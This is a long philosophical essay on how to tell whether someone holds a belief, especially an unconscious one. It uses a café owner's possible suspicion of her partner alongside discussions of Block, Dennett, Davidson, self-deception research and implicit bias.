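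Even by this standard, it isn't clear that Dana believes her partner may be stealing, because the best interpretation also has to account for her sincere denials. Dennett thinks that when people seem to deceive themselves, there is no fact about exactly what they believe.

Block argues that even perfect behaviour would not be enough. He imagines a list of every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which the second person's replies all make sense. The list would be extremely long but finite, since English has a finite number of words and people can only type so fast. Programmers write out the list, perhaps using the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, and load it into a machine. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When you answer, it finds the conversations that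 begin with all three lines, and so on.

Block's machine can respond sensibly to anything you type for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block was arguing against a behaviourist definition of intelligence, and by "intelligence" he meant something like having thought or reason. But if the machine doesn't think, it presumably doesn't believe what it prints either, so the example is also a problem for the idea that successful prediction is sufficient for belief.

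One objection is that nobody could build the machine, because by Block's rough estimate it would need 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that this doesn't matter if the question is what intelligence *is*, because a definition fails if something could logically satisfy it without being intelligent.

Block accepts that Martians with very different minds from ours could be intelligent, and he excludes only one way of producing replies. This responds to another worry, that he is being chauvinistic about machines that work differently from us.

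*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. This argument requires a flaw in the machine's side of the conversation. One possible flaw is that it could not discuss this morning's news unless the programmers had updated the list. Block replies that an intelligent castaway could not discuss the news either.

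Dennett's article supports a different reply. He points out that requiring a system to do slightly more can enormously increase its internal complexity. Brains are finite and fast, yet people keep learning new words and theories, so brains must have some compact way of representing things that they can reuse indefinitely. If so, being able to predict a living creature's behaviour in detail from its beliefs and desires is good evidence that it doesn't work like Block's machine.

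Block and Dennett seem to be right about different questions. Block gives a good reason to deny that predictability is all there is to belief, and Dennett explains why it can still be strong evidence of belief in creatures like us. Dana does not have 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations stored in her head, but she could easily have a look-up table with one entry, "if he closed, recount", which is more or less a habit. Another month of recounts would not help us tell this table from a suspicion. We would learn more from the refunds and marked banknotes, because the table has no entries for them.

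### Should cognitive scientists give up on belief?

So far, we have assumed that beliefs exist. Jenson (2015) argues in *The Belief Illusion* that cognitive scientists should drop the category of belief, because what people say and what they do point to such different beliefs. He does not object to using the word in everyday conversation.

Jenson starts from the philosopher William Wimsatt's idea that we can be confident something is real if several independent ways of measuring it agree. In the early twentieth century, when many scientists doubted that molecules existed, the physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen techniques for estimating the number of molecules in a fixed quantity of a substance, and they all gave practically the same answer. Jenson calls something "fragile" if independent and apparently reliable measures of it disagree radically and nobody can adequately explain why. His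 example is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought things released when they burned. Wood leaves ashes lighter than the wood, as the theory predicts, but metals get heavier when they burn.

Jenson argues that belief is fragile too. In a study by Carol Nemeroff and Paul Rozin, people refused to wear a sweater after hearing that it had belonged to Adolf Hitler, even if they heard that it had been thoroughly washed. They acted as though evil could contaminate them through clothing. Jenson's other main evidence comes from implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people sort faces and words using two keys. Most participants are slower when "African American" and "good" share a key than when "European American" and "good" do, but most also say that they like the two groups equally. In one large set of results, the average preference for white people was 0.80 standard deviations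 on the sorting tasks and 0.31 in people's own reports.

This evidence is weaker than Jenson suggests. The two averages differ in size but point in the same direction, and averages can't show how many individuals contradict themselves. The sorting tasks also may not measure beliefs. Jenson replies that people's preferences usually indicate what they believe, but someone can prefer Pepsi to Coca-Cola without having any particular belief about either. As for the sweater, Jenson says that participants denied believing that evil could pass into clothing. They may have been right about what they believed, and not wanted anything of Hitler's next to their skin. As Chisholm argued, behaviour depends on what people want as well as what they believe, so it can differ from what they say even when they report their beliefs correctly.

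If some conflicts remain after we allow for people's desires, the best reply is that speech and other behaviour sometimes draw on different beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, explain conflicts like these using a fragmented model of memory, in which separate stores can hold contradictory beliefs. Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, who sincerely asserts racial equality but reacts as though she didn't believe in it. On their account, someone like Juliet has an egalitarian belief that she uses in speech and conscious planning, and a racist belief in another fragment that affects, for example, whether she crosses the street to avoid someone. If they are right, the measures disagree because they are measuring different beliefs, and the disagreement is no reason to doubt that beliefs exist.

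Jenson thinks that attributing contradictory beliefs to people only makes them harder to understand. He imagines Sarah, a social scientist and civil rights activist who works in university admissions. She rejects a disproportionate number of applicants with names more common among African Americans. In his view, we learn little from hearing that she believes both that African Americans are intellectually equal and that they are inferior. Jenson tentatively suggests replacing these beliefs with two kinds of state, a "control representation" that governs what she says and an "automatic representation" that is more likely to take over when she is tired. He would therefore expect more bias in decisions she makes late in the day.

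Defenders of fragmentation can make the same prediction by saying that tiredness affects which fragment Sarah uses. The bigger danger is that they could explain *any* inconsistency afterwards by adding another fragment, so they need independent evidence of what people have stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest response times as one source, because people should take longer to infer something than to retrieve it. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should agree with "there are eight planets" faster than with "there are fewer than 127 planets".

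Jenson also doubts that a broad category of belief would be useful even if it had subtypes. "Tree" is a useful word in everyday life, but no biological group contains all trees and nothing else, and biologists can use more precise categories instead. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, however, think there are psychological generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. If these apply to the states behind both speech and behaviour, scientists have a good reason to keep the category. If they apply only to the states behind speech, it would be more natural to conclude that the states behind behaviour are not beliefs than that nobody believes anything.

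Dana's case would change little even if Jenson were right. Curry distinguishes the attitudes people attribute to one another in ordinary life from the states that cognitive scientists posit, and Jenson's argument is only about the states that scientists posit. A scientist who accepted the argument could say that Dana has a control representation of her partner as honest and an automatic representation of him as a possible thief. The accountant's 0.67 would then be the probability that she has the automatic representation, since the calculation doesn't depend on the state behind her recounts being a belief.

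## What the causal history of behaviour adds

Dana's accountant has so far looked at what she does, but not at how she came to do it. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford published an example that depends on where someone's behaviour comes from. Tom offers to quiz Jean about English history. Jean, who went to a French-Canadian school, sincerely says that he doesn't know any. He feels as though he is guessing, but he gets a good many answers right, including the year Elizabeth I died, 1603. Towards the end he vaguely recalls learning some English history at school, which he did.

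Radford concluded that Jean knew, but did not believe, that Elizabeth died in 1603. Moon, in *Knowledge and Belief*, sets out Radford's argument that Jean knew. Jean had once learned the date, so his answer was not a fluke, and he had evidently not forgotten it. He therefore remembered that Elizabeth died in 1603, and someone who remembers this knows it. Radford relied mainly on his own judgement about the case for the claim that Jean didn't believe it.

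Most philosophers think that nobody can know something without believing it. If they are right, and Jean does know the date, his case provides an argument for unconscious belief:

1. Jean knows that Elizabeth died in 1603.
2. Nobody can know something without believing it.
3. So Jean believes that Elizabeth died in 1603.
4. During the quiz he would not sincerely say that he believes it, and when he considers the question he only feels that he is guessing.
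5. So Jean has an unconscious belief.

Radford rejected the second premise. One reason to accept it, which Moon takes from Jason Stanley, is that "He knows the butler did it, but he doesn't believe he did it" sounds inconsistent. People do say things like "Fred doesn't believe it. He knows it." But Keith Lehrer compared this to saying that something isn't a house but a mansion, which doesn't deny that it is a house. Lehrer rejected the first premise, arguing that Jean doesn't know that his answer is correct and so doesn't know that Elizabeth died in 1603.

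In 1969, David Armstrong thought that Jean both knew and believed that Elizabeth died in 1603. He suggested that Jean might also believe that she did not die that year, and that people notice this belief and wrongly conclude that he lacks the true one. But Armstrong thought the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge.

Everyone in this dispute would presumably agree that if Jean had never studied English history and had guessed 1603 by luck, he would not have known it. One correct answer can't show whether he had learned the date or guessed it, but several can. If a guesser has a one in fifty chance of getting each date right, he would get three in a row right only once in 125,000 quizzes. Tom could therefore infer that Jean had learned some history while Jean still didn't remember learning it.

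### Asking people what the examinee believes

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, asked people on a university campus about a similar case. Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. When she reaches the question about it, the teacher announces that there is one minute left. Kate panics, can't recall the date, and writes "1603", thinking she is guessing. Of 30 people asked whether Kate *knew* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 87 per cent said yes, compared with 37 per cent of another 30 asked whether she *believed* it. Across five stories of this kind, people said yes to the knowledge question 77 per cent of the time and to the belief question 41 per cent of the time.

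The weakness of "believed" compared with "knew" doesn't seem to explain why people avoid the word. The researchers also ran a version in which Kate writes the wrong year, so that nobody could say she knew it, and still only 27 per cent said that she believed it. However, when they asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77 per cent said yes. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that some people took "thought" to mean something like "guessed". This is plausible, but it also shows how much the answers depend on the choice of verb.

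To explain how someone could know without believing, they draw on Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency. A juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air even if she usually drops them. Likewise, Kate has the capacity to get the date right, but while she is panicking, her tendency to rely on that date may be too weak to count as belief.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that the survey failed to distinguish judgements from standing beliefs. Kate makes no judgement about when Elizabeth died, because she can't consciously endorse any date. But she learned the date and still has it in memory, which is presumably why she writes it down. Rose and Schaffer compare her to a fragile glass in careful packaging. The glass is still fragile, but the packaging masks this by keeping it from breaking when someone hits it.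 Similarly, Kate's panic masks a belief she has had all along.

Rose and Schaffer first repeated the survey, asking each person both questions. About half said that Kate knew but did not believe. They then asked whether she still believed it, explaining that this only required her to have the date stored in her mind, whether or not she could recall it. This time 61 per cent said that she both knew and believed, and only about a fifth said that she knew but did not believe.

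This result is weaker than it looks, because by that definition people also believe the grammatical rules they follow but cannot state, and the information about retinal images that their visual systems use. Someone could agree that Kate still held the date in her mind without agreeing that she believed it in any more demanding sense.

Their other method is better. They added a student called Dave, who had studied as much as Kate but was asleep during the exam, and asked whether *he* believed that Elizabeth died in 1603. Sleepers don't make judgements, so this question should make people think about standing beliefs without defining "believe" for them. 83 per cent said that Dave believed it. The same participants then answered the original question about Kate, and 47 per cent said that she both knew and believed, while again only about a fifth said that she knew without believing.

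In *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013), Dylan Murray, Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood reported four more studies. One was about Karen, who learns at university the evidence that the earth goes round the sun, but still maintains that it does not, as she was taught at home. People who said that Karen knew that the earth goes round the sun were likely to deny that she believed it. Wesley Buckwalter, Rose and John Turri then asked whether she thought so "at least on some level", and very few people attributed knowledge without also attributing this weaker kind of belief. In *Knowledge Requires Belief* (2019), Baumann suggests that there are two notions of belief, which often differ in how much conviction they involve, and that knowledge requires only one of them.

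We can learn from surveys like these how people use the word "believe", but not how the date is stored in Jean's mind. To find out, Tom could tell Jean that the Gunpowder Plot took place in 1605 and ask whether Elizabeth lived to hear of it. If Jean kept getting questions like this right while feeling that he was guessing, the date would be combining with other things he knows, which would be better evidence of a standing belief than his saying "1603" again. Kate is a weaker example of unconscious belief, since she will probably be able to recall the date as soon as she calms down.

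### When only the observer knows the history

Jean eventually remembers something about where his answers came from. In other cases, an observer knows how someone's behaviour began, but the person never finds out.

In an experiment Freud described in 1912, a doctor hypnotises a man and orders him to do something half an hour after he wakes. The man wakes, remembers nothing of the order, and carries it out at the right time. Suppose the order was to open an umbrella indoors, and the man says he wanted to check it for holes. The doctor knows he would not have opened it without the order. Some psychologists suspect that hypnotised people are partly playing a role, but suppose this man isn't.

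It doesn't follow that he had an unconscious *belief*. The doctor gave him a command, and a command doesn't represent anything as true. An unconscious intention to open the umbrella would explain what he did at least as well, and so would a simple response in which a signal triggers the movement. We could distinguish the intention from the response by locking the umbrella in a cupboard. A man who intended to open it might look for the key or borrow another umbrella, whereas a response tied to that umbrella wouldn't lead him to do either.

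The doctor could instead have suggested a claim, such as that a certain chair was wet. If the man later avoided the chair, put a towel on it and warned someone else not to sit there, without being able to say why, the case for an unconscious belief would be much stronger. So besides knowing that a suggestion caused the man's behaviour, the observer needs to know what the suggestion was and how flexibly he acts on it.

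The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a more puzzling case in 1911. One of his patients had amnesia that left her old memories and her reasoning largely intact, but she could not remember recent events. He greeted her every day, and she never recognised him. One day he hid a pin in his hand and pricked her as they shook hands. When he later reached for her hand, she pulled it away, though she did not remember the pin.

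Nobody had ordered her to pull away, so the most likely explanations are a conditioned response and a belief. A conditioned response could have formed when she felt pain while touching Claparède's hand, and it would explain why she pulled away. But when he pressed her for a reason, she said that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. A link between his hand and fear would not by itself explain why she mentioned pins, so she must have retained some information about what had happened.

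Even so, her remark doesn't establish that she had an unconscious belief. She was evidently aware of thinking that people sometimes hide pins in their hands, but she didn't know why this had occurred to her, much as someone can believe that spinach is healthy without remembering who told her so. To test whether she also unconsciously believed that *this* man might prick her, Claparède could have seen whether she would shake hands with a nurse, or take his own hand after he had shown her it was empty. If she had shaken hands with the nurse but still refused his empty hand, that would suggest she was responding to him rather than acting on a belief about a pin.

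In another kind of case, the observer knows only what happened a moment earlier. Augusto (2009), in *Do Unconscious Beliefs Yield Knowledge?*, describes D.B., who lost the left half of his visual field in 1973 when surgeons removed part of his visual cortex. D.B. said he saw nothing there, but when researchers made him guess, he could point to lights and tell an X from an O. This ability is called blindsight. Augusto attributes unconscious beliefs to people like D.B. and argues that such beliefs can be knowledge.

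Augusto considers a belief justified if it "works", meaning that it does not contradict the external world. Taken literally, this makes a lucky guess as justified as a memory, so it can't explain why it matters that Jean once learned the date. It is also doubtful that D.B. had beliefs about the letters. Augusto notes that researchers have to force patients like D.B. to choose, and that some become annoyed when asked to report something that isn't there for them. If D.B. could use the information only to make these forced choices, it was much less integrated with his other beliefs and goals than an ordinary belief is.

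### Could a state's history determine what it is about?

In these examples, the history of someone's behaviour is evidence about which state produced it. Similarly, a patient's recent trip to the tropics may help a doctor diagnose malaria, but the disease would be malaria wherever he caught it. Some philosophers think history is also part of what gives a state such as a belief its content, just as being caused by the sun is part of what makes a burn sunburn. A burn that looked exactly the same but came from a lamp would not be sunburn. Donald Davidson gave history a third role, distinguishing the reason someone acts on from other reasons she has.

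Fred Dretske held that a state represents something if it has the *function* of indicating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these magnets guide them towards deeper water, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is toxic to them. So we might say that the magnets represent the direction of safe water. Dretske denied that such bacteria have full beliefs, because he thought beliefs require many such systems working together, acquired partly through learning. He considered exactly how many are needed to be a question of terminology.

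In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske explained how learning could give a state its function. Suppose some state of an animal's brain usually occurs when food is nearby. If approaching at those moments brings food, the animal learns to approach whenever the state occurs. The state now controls the animal's movements *because* of what it indicates, which gives the state the function of indicating food. The state can then be mistaken, for example when a decoy produces it.

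Millikan's theory grounds a state's content in what similar states did for the organism's ancestors, and usually starts from evolution. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) uses this theory to argue against Searle that even states that could never become conscious can have content.

Neither theory should require every belief to have its own history. Dana could suspect her partner of theft the first time she saw anything odd, even though that suspicion had never guided her actions before. Dretske and Millikan can reply that she already had ways of representing her partner, money and theft, each with its own history, and that she combined them into a new thought.

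In 1987, Davidson tested the importance of history with an imaginary case. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson's body as he stands nearby and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" walks home, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, and seems to write philosophy papers. Davidson denied that Swampman could recognise anyone, since it had never met anyone. He also denied that it could mean anything by its words, or have any thoughts, because it had never learned what the words were for. Millikan similarly accepted that an accidental duplicate of a person would have no beliefs.

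Many people find this hard to accept, because Swampman would do everything that Davidson would have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an imaginary alien called Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan although nobody knows his origin or inner workings. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, and hardly anyone would first ask where he came from. A dispositionalist can say the same about Swampman.

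The case that a belief requires a causal history is stronger for beliefs about particular people. Suppose lightning creates a copy of Dana, and the copy goes to the café and counts the till again. She has never met Dana's partner, and nothing yet connects her with him rather than with another man who looks just like him. So she may not suspect him in particular, although it is natural to say that she does. It is less clear why she would need a past to believe that money can go missing. History may therefore help determine whom or what a belief is about without being necessary for having beliefs at all.

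If the copy kept working at the café, she would soon have a history with the partner, and Davidson could then agree that she had begun to have thoughts about him. It would be odd if nobody, including her, could notice when this happened. But this oddity doesn't affect the real Dana, who has known her partner for years. (For a language model, training would presumably have to supply the relevant history.)

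### Having a reason and acting on it

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Dana does suspect her partner, but her insurer requires a recount whenever he closes because his name is not on the policy. Her suspicion gives her a reason to recount, but she might recount only because of the insurer. Davidson argued that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action. If Dana stopped as soon as the insurer dropped the rule, that would suggest her suspicion had not been causing the recounts, though she might still suspect her partner.

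Davidson later noticed that causation isn't enough either. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber realises he could save himself by letting go, and the thought shakes him so much that he loses his grip. His belief and desire cause him to let go, but he doesn't do it on purpose. Dana's suspicion could cause her recounts in a similarly indirect way. She might be so uneasy around her partner that she makes mistakes when filling in the takings sheet on his nights, and has to count again to correct them. She would then be recounting because of her suspicion, but not to find out whether he had stolen anything.

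### How beliefs respond to evidence

It also helps to know how a state changes after it forms. A state is evidence-responsive if it tends to form, strengthen, weaken or vanish as the evidence for its content changes. If you believe it is raining but see that it is dry outside, you will normally stop believing it. But a visitor to the Grand Canyon Skywalk may keep trembling however many engineers tell her it is safe.

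Responsiveness to evidence doesn't distinguish beliefs from other states perfectly. A mother may go on believing that her son is innocent after everyone else has accepted the proof of his guilt. And a conditioned response can change with experience. If Claparède had shaken his patient's hand a hundred times without a pin, she might have stopped pulling away. This would not show that she had believed anything, because conditioned responses often fade when the pain no longer comes.

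Behaviour is stronger evidence of belief if a *single* piece of information can change it, especially if several kinds of information could each do so. Someone who believes that a dog is dangerous can change her mind when she sees it playing with a baby, when its vet tells her that it is gentle, or when she realises that she has confused it with another dog. A conditioned response is less likely to change in all of these ways, since some of them involve no new contact with the dog. Researchers have run related tests on people's implicit attitudes and on chimpanzees.

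### Dana and the banknote

Suppose the accountant then learns from an employee that Dana saw her partner pocket a banknote from the till, and finds that her recounts began the following week. After looking at the calendar, the accountant had put the probability that suspicion explained the recounts at 0.67, compared with 0.21 for habit and 0.13 for a wish for tidy accounts. If suspicion is the explanation, there is a good chance, say 0.5, that the recounts would begin that week. Habit or a wish for tidy accounts could have led her to start in any week, so the accountant puts the chance of that timing at only 0.05 under either explanation. The new evidence raises the probability of suspicion to about 0.95.

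The accountant should check how unusual such an incident was. If Dana saw something equally suspicious about once a month, even a habit would have about a one in four chance of starting in the week after one of these incidents. Changing both 0.05s to 0.25 lowers the probability of suspicion to 0.80. It is easy to mistake a coincidence for a cause when looking back through someone's life to explain what they do, because almost any week will contain something that seems relevant.

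Dana may also have suspected her partner when she started recounting, then lost the suspicion but kept the habit. This habit would also have begun in the week after she saw the note, so the timing is better evidence that she suspected him then than that she suspects him now. If this possibility accounts for half of the 0.21 probability that the accountant gave to habit, and has the same 0.5 chance of starting that week, the probability that she still suspects him is about 0.84 rather than 0.95.

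The accountant could learn more if the note turned out to have an innocent explanation. Suppose an employee mentions in passing that the till was short of change that morning, so Dana's partner put in £20 of his own and later took it back. Dana accepts this, and nobody mentions her recounts. If she was recounting because the note had made her suspicious, she should do it less often or stop, whereas if it was a habit, she would probably continue. The casual mention matters because if someone told her the recounts looked insulting, she might stop out of embarrassment.

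Suppose the accountant thinks she has a 0.6 chance of stopping the recounts within a month if suspicion explained them, and a 0.1 chance if it didn't. Starting from 0.95, the probability that she had been acting on a suspicion rises to about 0.99 if she stops and falls to about 0.89 if she doesn't. The fall is small because even someone who had been suspicious might continue, either because she has other reasons for doubt or because she thinks it worth checking for a few more weeks.

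If Dana stopped recounting, and began again after the employee admitted inventing the story, her behaviour would be very hard to explain as a habit. But if she kept recounting for years after sincerely accepting the explanation, and nothing else made her doubt her partner, there would be less and less reason to call the state behind the recounting a belief, even if it had begun as one.

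## Self-deception and implicit bias

If Dana does suspect her partner, we still need to explain why she is unaware of it. Perhaps she doesn't want it to be true. She couldn't run the café without him, and for years she has told everyone how lucky she is to have him. Many people would say that she is deceiving herself, but philosophers disagree about whether self-deception involves an unconscious belief.

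When one person deceives another, the deceiver normally knows the truth and intends to hide it. The traditional view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes it, applies this model to a single person. Self-deceivers would then have to believe something and its opposite at once, and get themselves to believe what they know is false. It is hard to see how anyone could hold both beliefs, or be deceived while knowing exactly how the deception works.

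### Does a self-deceiver secretly know the truth?

The philosopher Robert Audi thinks that a self-deceiver believes the truth and does not also believe the falsehood. On his account, roughly, Dana is deceiving herself if she correctly but unconsciously believes that her partner may be stealing, sincerely denies it, and has some desire that helps to explain both the denial and her unawareness. She has only one belief about this, so she doesn't hold contradictory beliefs. Her denial expresses a judgement that no standing belief supports. But Dana also leaves her partner to close the café alone, which is odd if she doesn't believe at all that he is honest.

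Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, defends almost the reverse view, that a self-deceiver normally has one false belief and no hidden true one. His example is Sam, who has long believed, with good reason, that his wife Sally would never have an affair. Now she often comes home late, makes excuses to go out after dinner, and has been to the theatre with a Mr Jones. Sam still believes, falsely, that she is faithful. He may reason that if she were having an affair with Jones, she wouldn't let anyone see them together. His wish for a faithful wife makes this reasoning attractive, but he need not intend to fool himself or ever have believed that she was unfaithful.

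According to Mele, someone deceives herself in acquiring a belief if the belief is false, a motive biases how she treats the evidence, this biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way, and her evidence better supports the opposite conclusion.

There is good evidence that motives can bias people's beliefs. Ziva Kunda (1987) had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine could cause a breast disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but not when the reported danger was modest. Perhaps the women at risk looked harder for flaws in the article, or read it less carefully. They need not have first accepted its conclusion and then hidden that belief from themselves.

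Some philosophers reply that people like Sam also treat their wives with distrust, which suggests that they believe the truth at some level. Mele answers that Sam could believe that Sally is faithful and also believe that there is a significant chance he is wrong. This is a good answer to the claim that Sam has contradictory beliefs, but it doesn't remove the unconscious belief from Dana's case. Her disputed belief was only that her partner *may* be stealing. If she sincerely denies even that, her belief that there is a significant chance of theft would be unconscious.

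Audi complained that Mele's account leaves out the tension between what self-deceivers say and what they know. In a commentary on Mele's article, Michael Losonsky makes a similar point using the example of a racist historian who ignores evidence against his theories. The historian could meet all four of Mele's conditions, but we would call him prejudiced, not self-deceived. Losonsky thinks that self-deceivers, unlike the historian, keep being bothered by the evidence, for example through a nagging doubt. This seems true of many self-deceivers, but people are aware of a doubt while it is nagging them, so the tension could be real without involving an unconscious belief.

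### Recognising one's own voice

In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) claimed to have shown experimentally that some people deceive themselves in the traditional sense. By their criteria, a self-deceiver must hold two contradictory beliefs at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it.

In Gur and Sackeim's first experiment, 60 students listened to recorded voices and said whose they were. Some mistook their own voice for someone else's, but their skin still showed the change in sweating that usually accompanies recognition. Gur and Sackeim inferred that at some level these students believed the voice was theirs. In a second experiment, also with 60 students, the researchers first made people experience success or failure. Those who had failed made more mistakes about their own voices, and those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other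 people's. This suggests that people are less ready to recognise themselves just after doing badly.

The second result supports the idea that motives affect what people recognise, which Audi and Mele both accept. Only the sweating is evidence of a hidden true belief, and Mele objects that people's bodies may react to a voice they have not identified even unconsciously. *Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985) reports almost exactly the same results with voices that were not the listener's own. Mele says these were the voices of acquaintances. So people may have been reacting to a familiar voice without believing it was theirs.

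In their reply to Mele, Sackeim and Gur complain that he seems to accept only people's own reports as evidence of what they believe. That would make it impossible to detect an unconscious belief by experiment. But Mele can accept other evidence, as long as it distinguishes a belief from a bodily reaction. For example, an experimenter could announce that whoever was speaking on the tape may go home early. If someone who had just denied that the voice was hers began to pack her bag, this would be much better evidence than sweating that she believed it was hers.

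A later experiment is similarly hard to interpret. PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self deception* reports that people sweated most when they were deceiving someone, least when they were telling the truth, and an intermediate amount when they were uncertain how well they had really performed. The researchers saw the intermediate result as a trace of unconscious deception, but uncertainty may itself be mildly stressful.

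Sackeim and Gur also have an argument that doesn't depend on sweating. They ask how someone could avoid threatening information without recognising that it is threatening. Christian Perring, another of Mele's commentators, describes a case that suggests an answer. When eight-year-old Andrew's brother starts telling him that his pet rabbit has died, Andrew covers his ears, yells and runs from the room, and goes on believing that the rabbit is alive. He must have been worried that bad news was coming, but he didn't need to believe that the rabbit was dead. Similarly, Dana could avoid looking into her partner's spending because she suspects what she might find. In many cases of self-deception, suspicion seems to be enough to explain the avoidance.

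The biologist Robert Trivers argued that self-deception evolved because people who don't know they are lying are less likely to give themselves away. Mele points out that a hidden true belief would not help them hide the lie, and could be a disadvantage if it made them sweat. If Trivers is right, this is a reason to expect self-deceivers to lack the true belief altogether.

### Holding an arm in cold water

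In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 students to hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it, once before exercise and once after. According to the Stanford University News Service, the students thought the experiment was about how rapid temperature changes affect the heart rate. Before the second attempt, the experimenters told some of them that people with the healthier of two heart types can tolerate cold water for longer after exercise. They told the others the opposite.

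Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they thought was healthier. Exercise alone can't explain this, because the two groups had heard opposite accounts of which direction that was. The students also couldn't have hoped to improve their hearts by keeping an arm in the water or taking it out. They seem to have wanted a sign of good health and to have produced one, yet most denied making any conscious effort to do so.

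Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of these students believed they had not tried to change their tolerance, but unconsciously believed that they had. Mele thinks the students' behaviour can be explained without the unconscious belief. They wanted healthy hearts and believed that a change in tolerance would be a good sign, which he thinks is enough to explain what they did, whether or not they had any belief about what they were trying to do. He compares them to Ann, who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love but believes, both consciously and unconsciously, that she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer.

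Ariela Lazar objects, in another commentary, that this comparison conflates being wrong about why one is doing something with being unaware that one is doing it. People can easily make the first mistake, as Ann does, but it is harder to see how they could prolong the test for a reason without recognising that they are prolonging it. One possible answer is that a student who hoped for a healthy heart might pay less attention to the pain, find the water bearable for longer, and take her arm out when it became unbearable, as she had agreed to. She would not need to represent herself as prolonging the test, even unconsciously. The experiment therefore supports Mele's account better than Audi's, although it doesn't exclude a hidden belief.

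### Denying a paralysed arm

Mele ended his article by challenging readers to find convincing evidence that any self-deceiver holds contradictory beliefs. According to *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?*, the philosopher Neil Levy answered in 2009 that people with anosognosia do. These patients apparently believe that nothing is wrong with them, but some of their behaviour suggests that they are somehow aware of their illness.

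In 1995, the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran described a woman who insisted after a stroke that she could use her paralysed left arm. When he put ice-cold water in her left ear, which stimulates the brain's balance system, she said that the arm had been paralysed for several days. Later she again denied that it was paralysed.

She could not have discovered at that moment that her arm had been useless for *days*, so she had probably stored this information while she was denying it. We would still need to know whether it guided her actions in the meantime. If she had turned down tasks that needed two hands and accepted similar ones that needed one, we could reasonably say that she unconsciously believed her arm was paralysed. Even then, she might not have been deceiving herself, because brain damage could have made her unaware of this belief even if she had no wish to avoid it.

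### What does Juliet believe?

Some people act against what they sincerely say without any obvious self-deception. An example is Schwitzgebel's Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the evidence carefully and argues sincerely and vehemently that all races are equally intelligent. But on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from a black student than from a white one. A black job applicant has to give her more evidence of intelligence than a white one to convince her, and her bias affects her marking. Juliet may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

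Aaron Zimmerman and Gendler would say that Juliet believes what she judges. They think that beliefs respond to evidence and argument, and that her other reactions come from habit or, in Gendler's term, alief. Zimmerman points out that if someone absent-mindedly takes her rubbish to where the bin used to be, nobody would call her ignorant or try to persuade her by argument that the bin has moved. Schwitzgebel replies that this contrast between belief and habit is too sharp. When he starts parking somewhere new, the direction in which he sets off from his office may change at once, without further thought, whereas many liberals would be slow to change their view of racial equality if good evidence against it appeared. Juliet's bias also affects her conscious judgements about which students are bright, not only her reflexes.

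On David Hunter's view, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent but is alienated from this belief, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish she didn't. Schwitzgebel says he would lean towards this answer if he had to choose between the two beliefs, because it better describes how Juliet treats the people around her. But this answer ignores too much of what we would normally count as evidence of belief. Juliet reasons from racial equality when she reflects, defends it in arguments and is shocked by racist remarks.

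Darrell Rowbottom has suggested that beliefs in similar cases change with the situation. If hers do, she may believe in equality during a debate but not in class, and it is unclear what she believes while mowing the lawn. She could also agree with a black student's essay on racial equality while giving it too low a mark, which is hard to explain if she has only one of the two attitudes at a time.

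Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can explain that essay because they think Juliet has both beliefs in separate stores. One process could use her egalitarian belief to assess the essay's conclusion while another used her racist belief to assess its quality. Schwitzgebel objects that perhaps neither representation is integrated enough to be clearly a belief. We could test this by asking Juliet to bet on quizzes between teams she has never met. If she repeatedly bet against the team with more black members, her racist representation would be affecting a new kind of decision. The more kinds of decision it affected, the weaker Schwitzgebel's objection would be.

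Schwitzgebel himself holds that Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. He compares her to his computer, which is stable except when it has recently printed something. He could tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that the computer is stable, but he shouldn't say so to a friend who wants to print a dissertation. Similarly, we can say that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, but not if a black student is deciding whether to take her class.

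Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that such cases lack an obvious answer because the descriptions leave so much out, not because there is no answer. They also want to explain why Juliet's reactions are divided, which calling her an in-between case doesn't do. Schwitzgebel could accept that psychologists should look for the mechanism but deny that it would settle what she believes. But if two separate stores turned out to produce her reactions, it would be strange to ignore this when deciding how to describe her.

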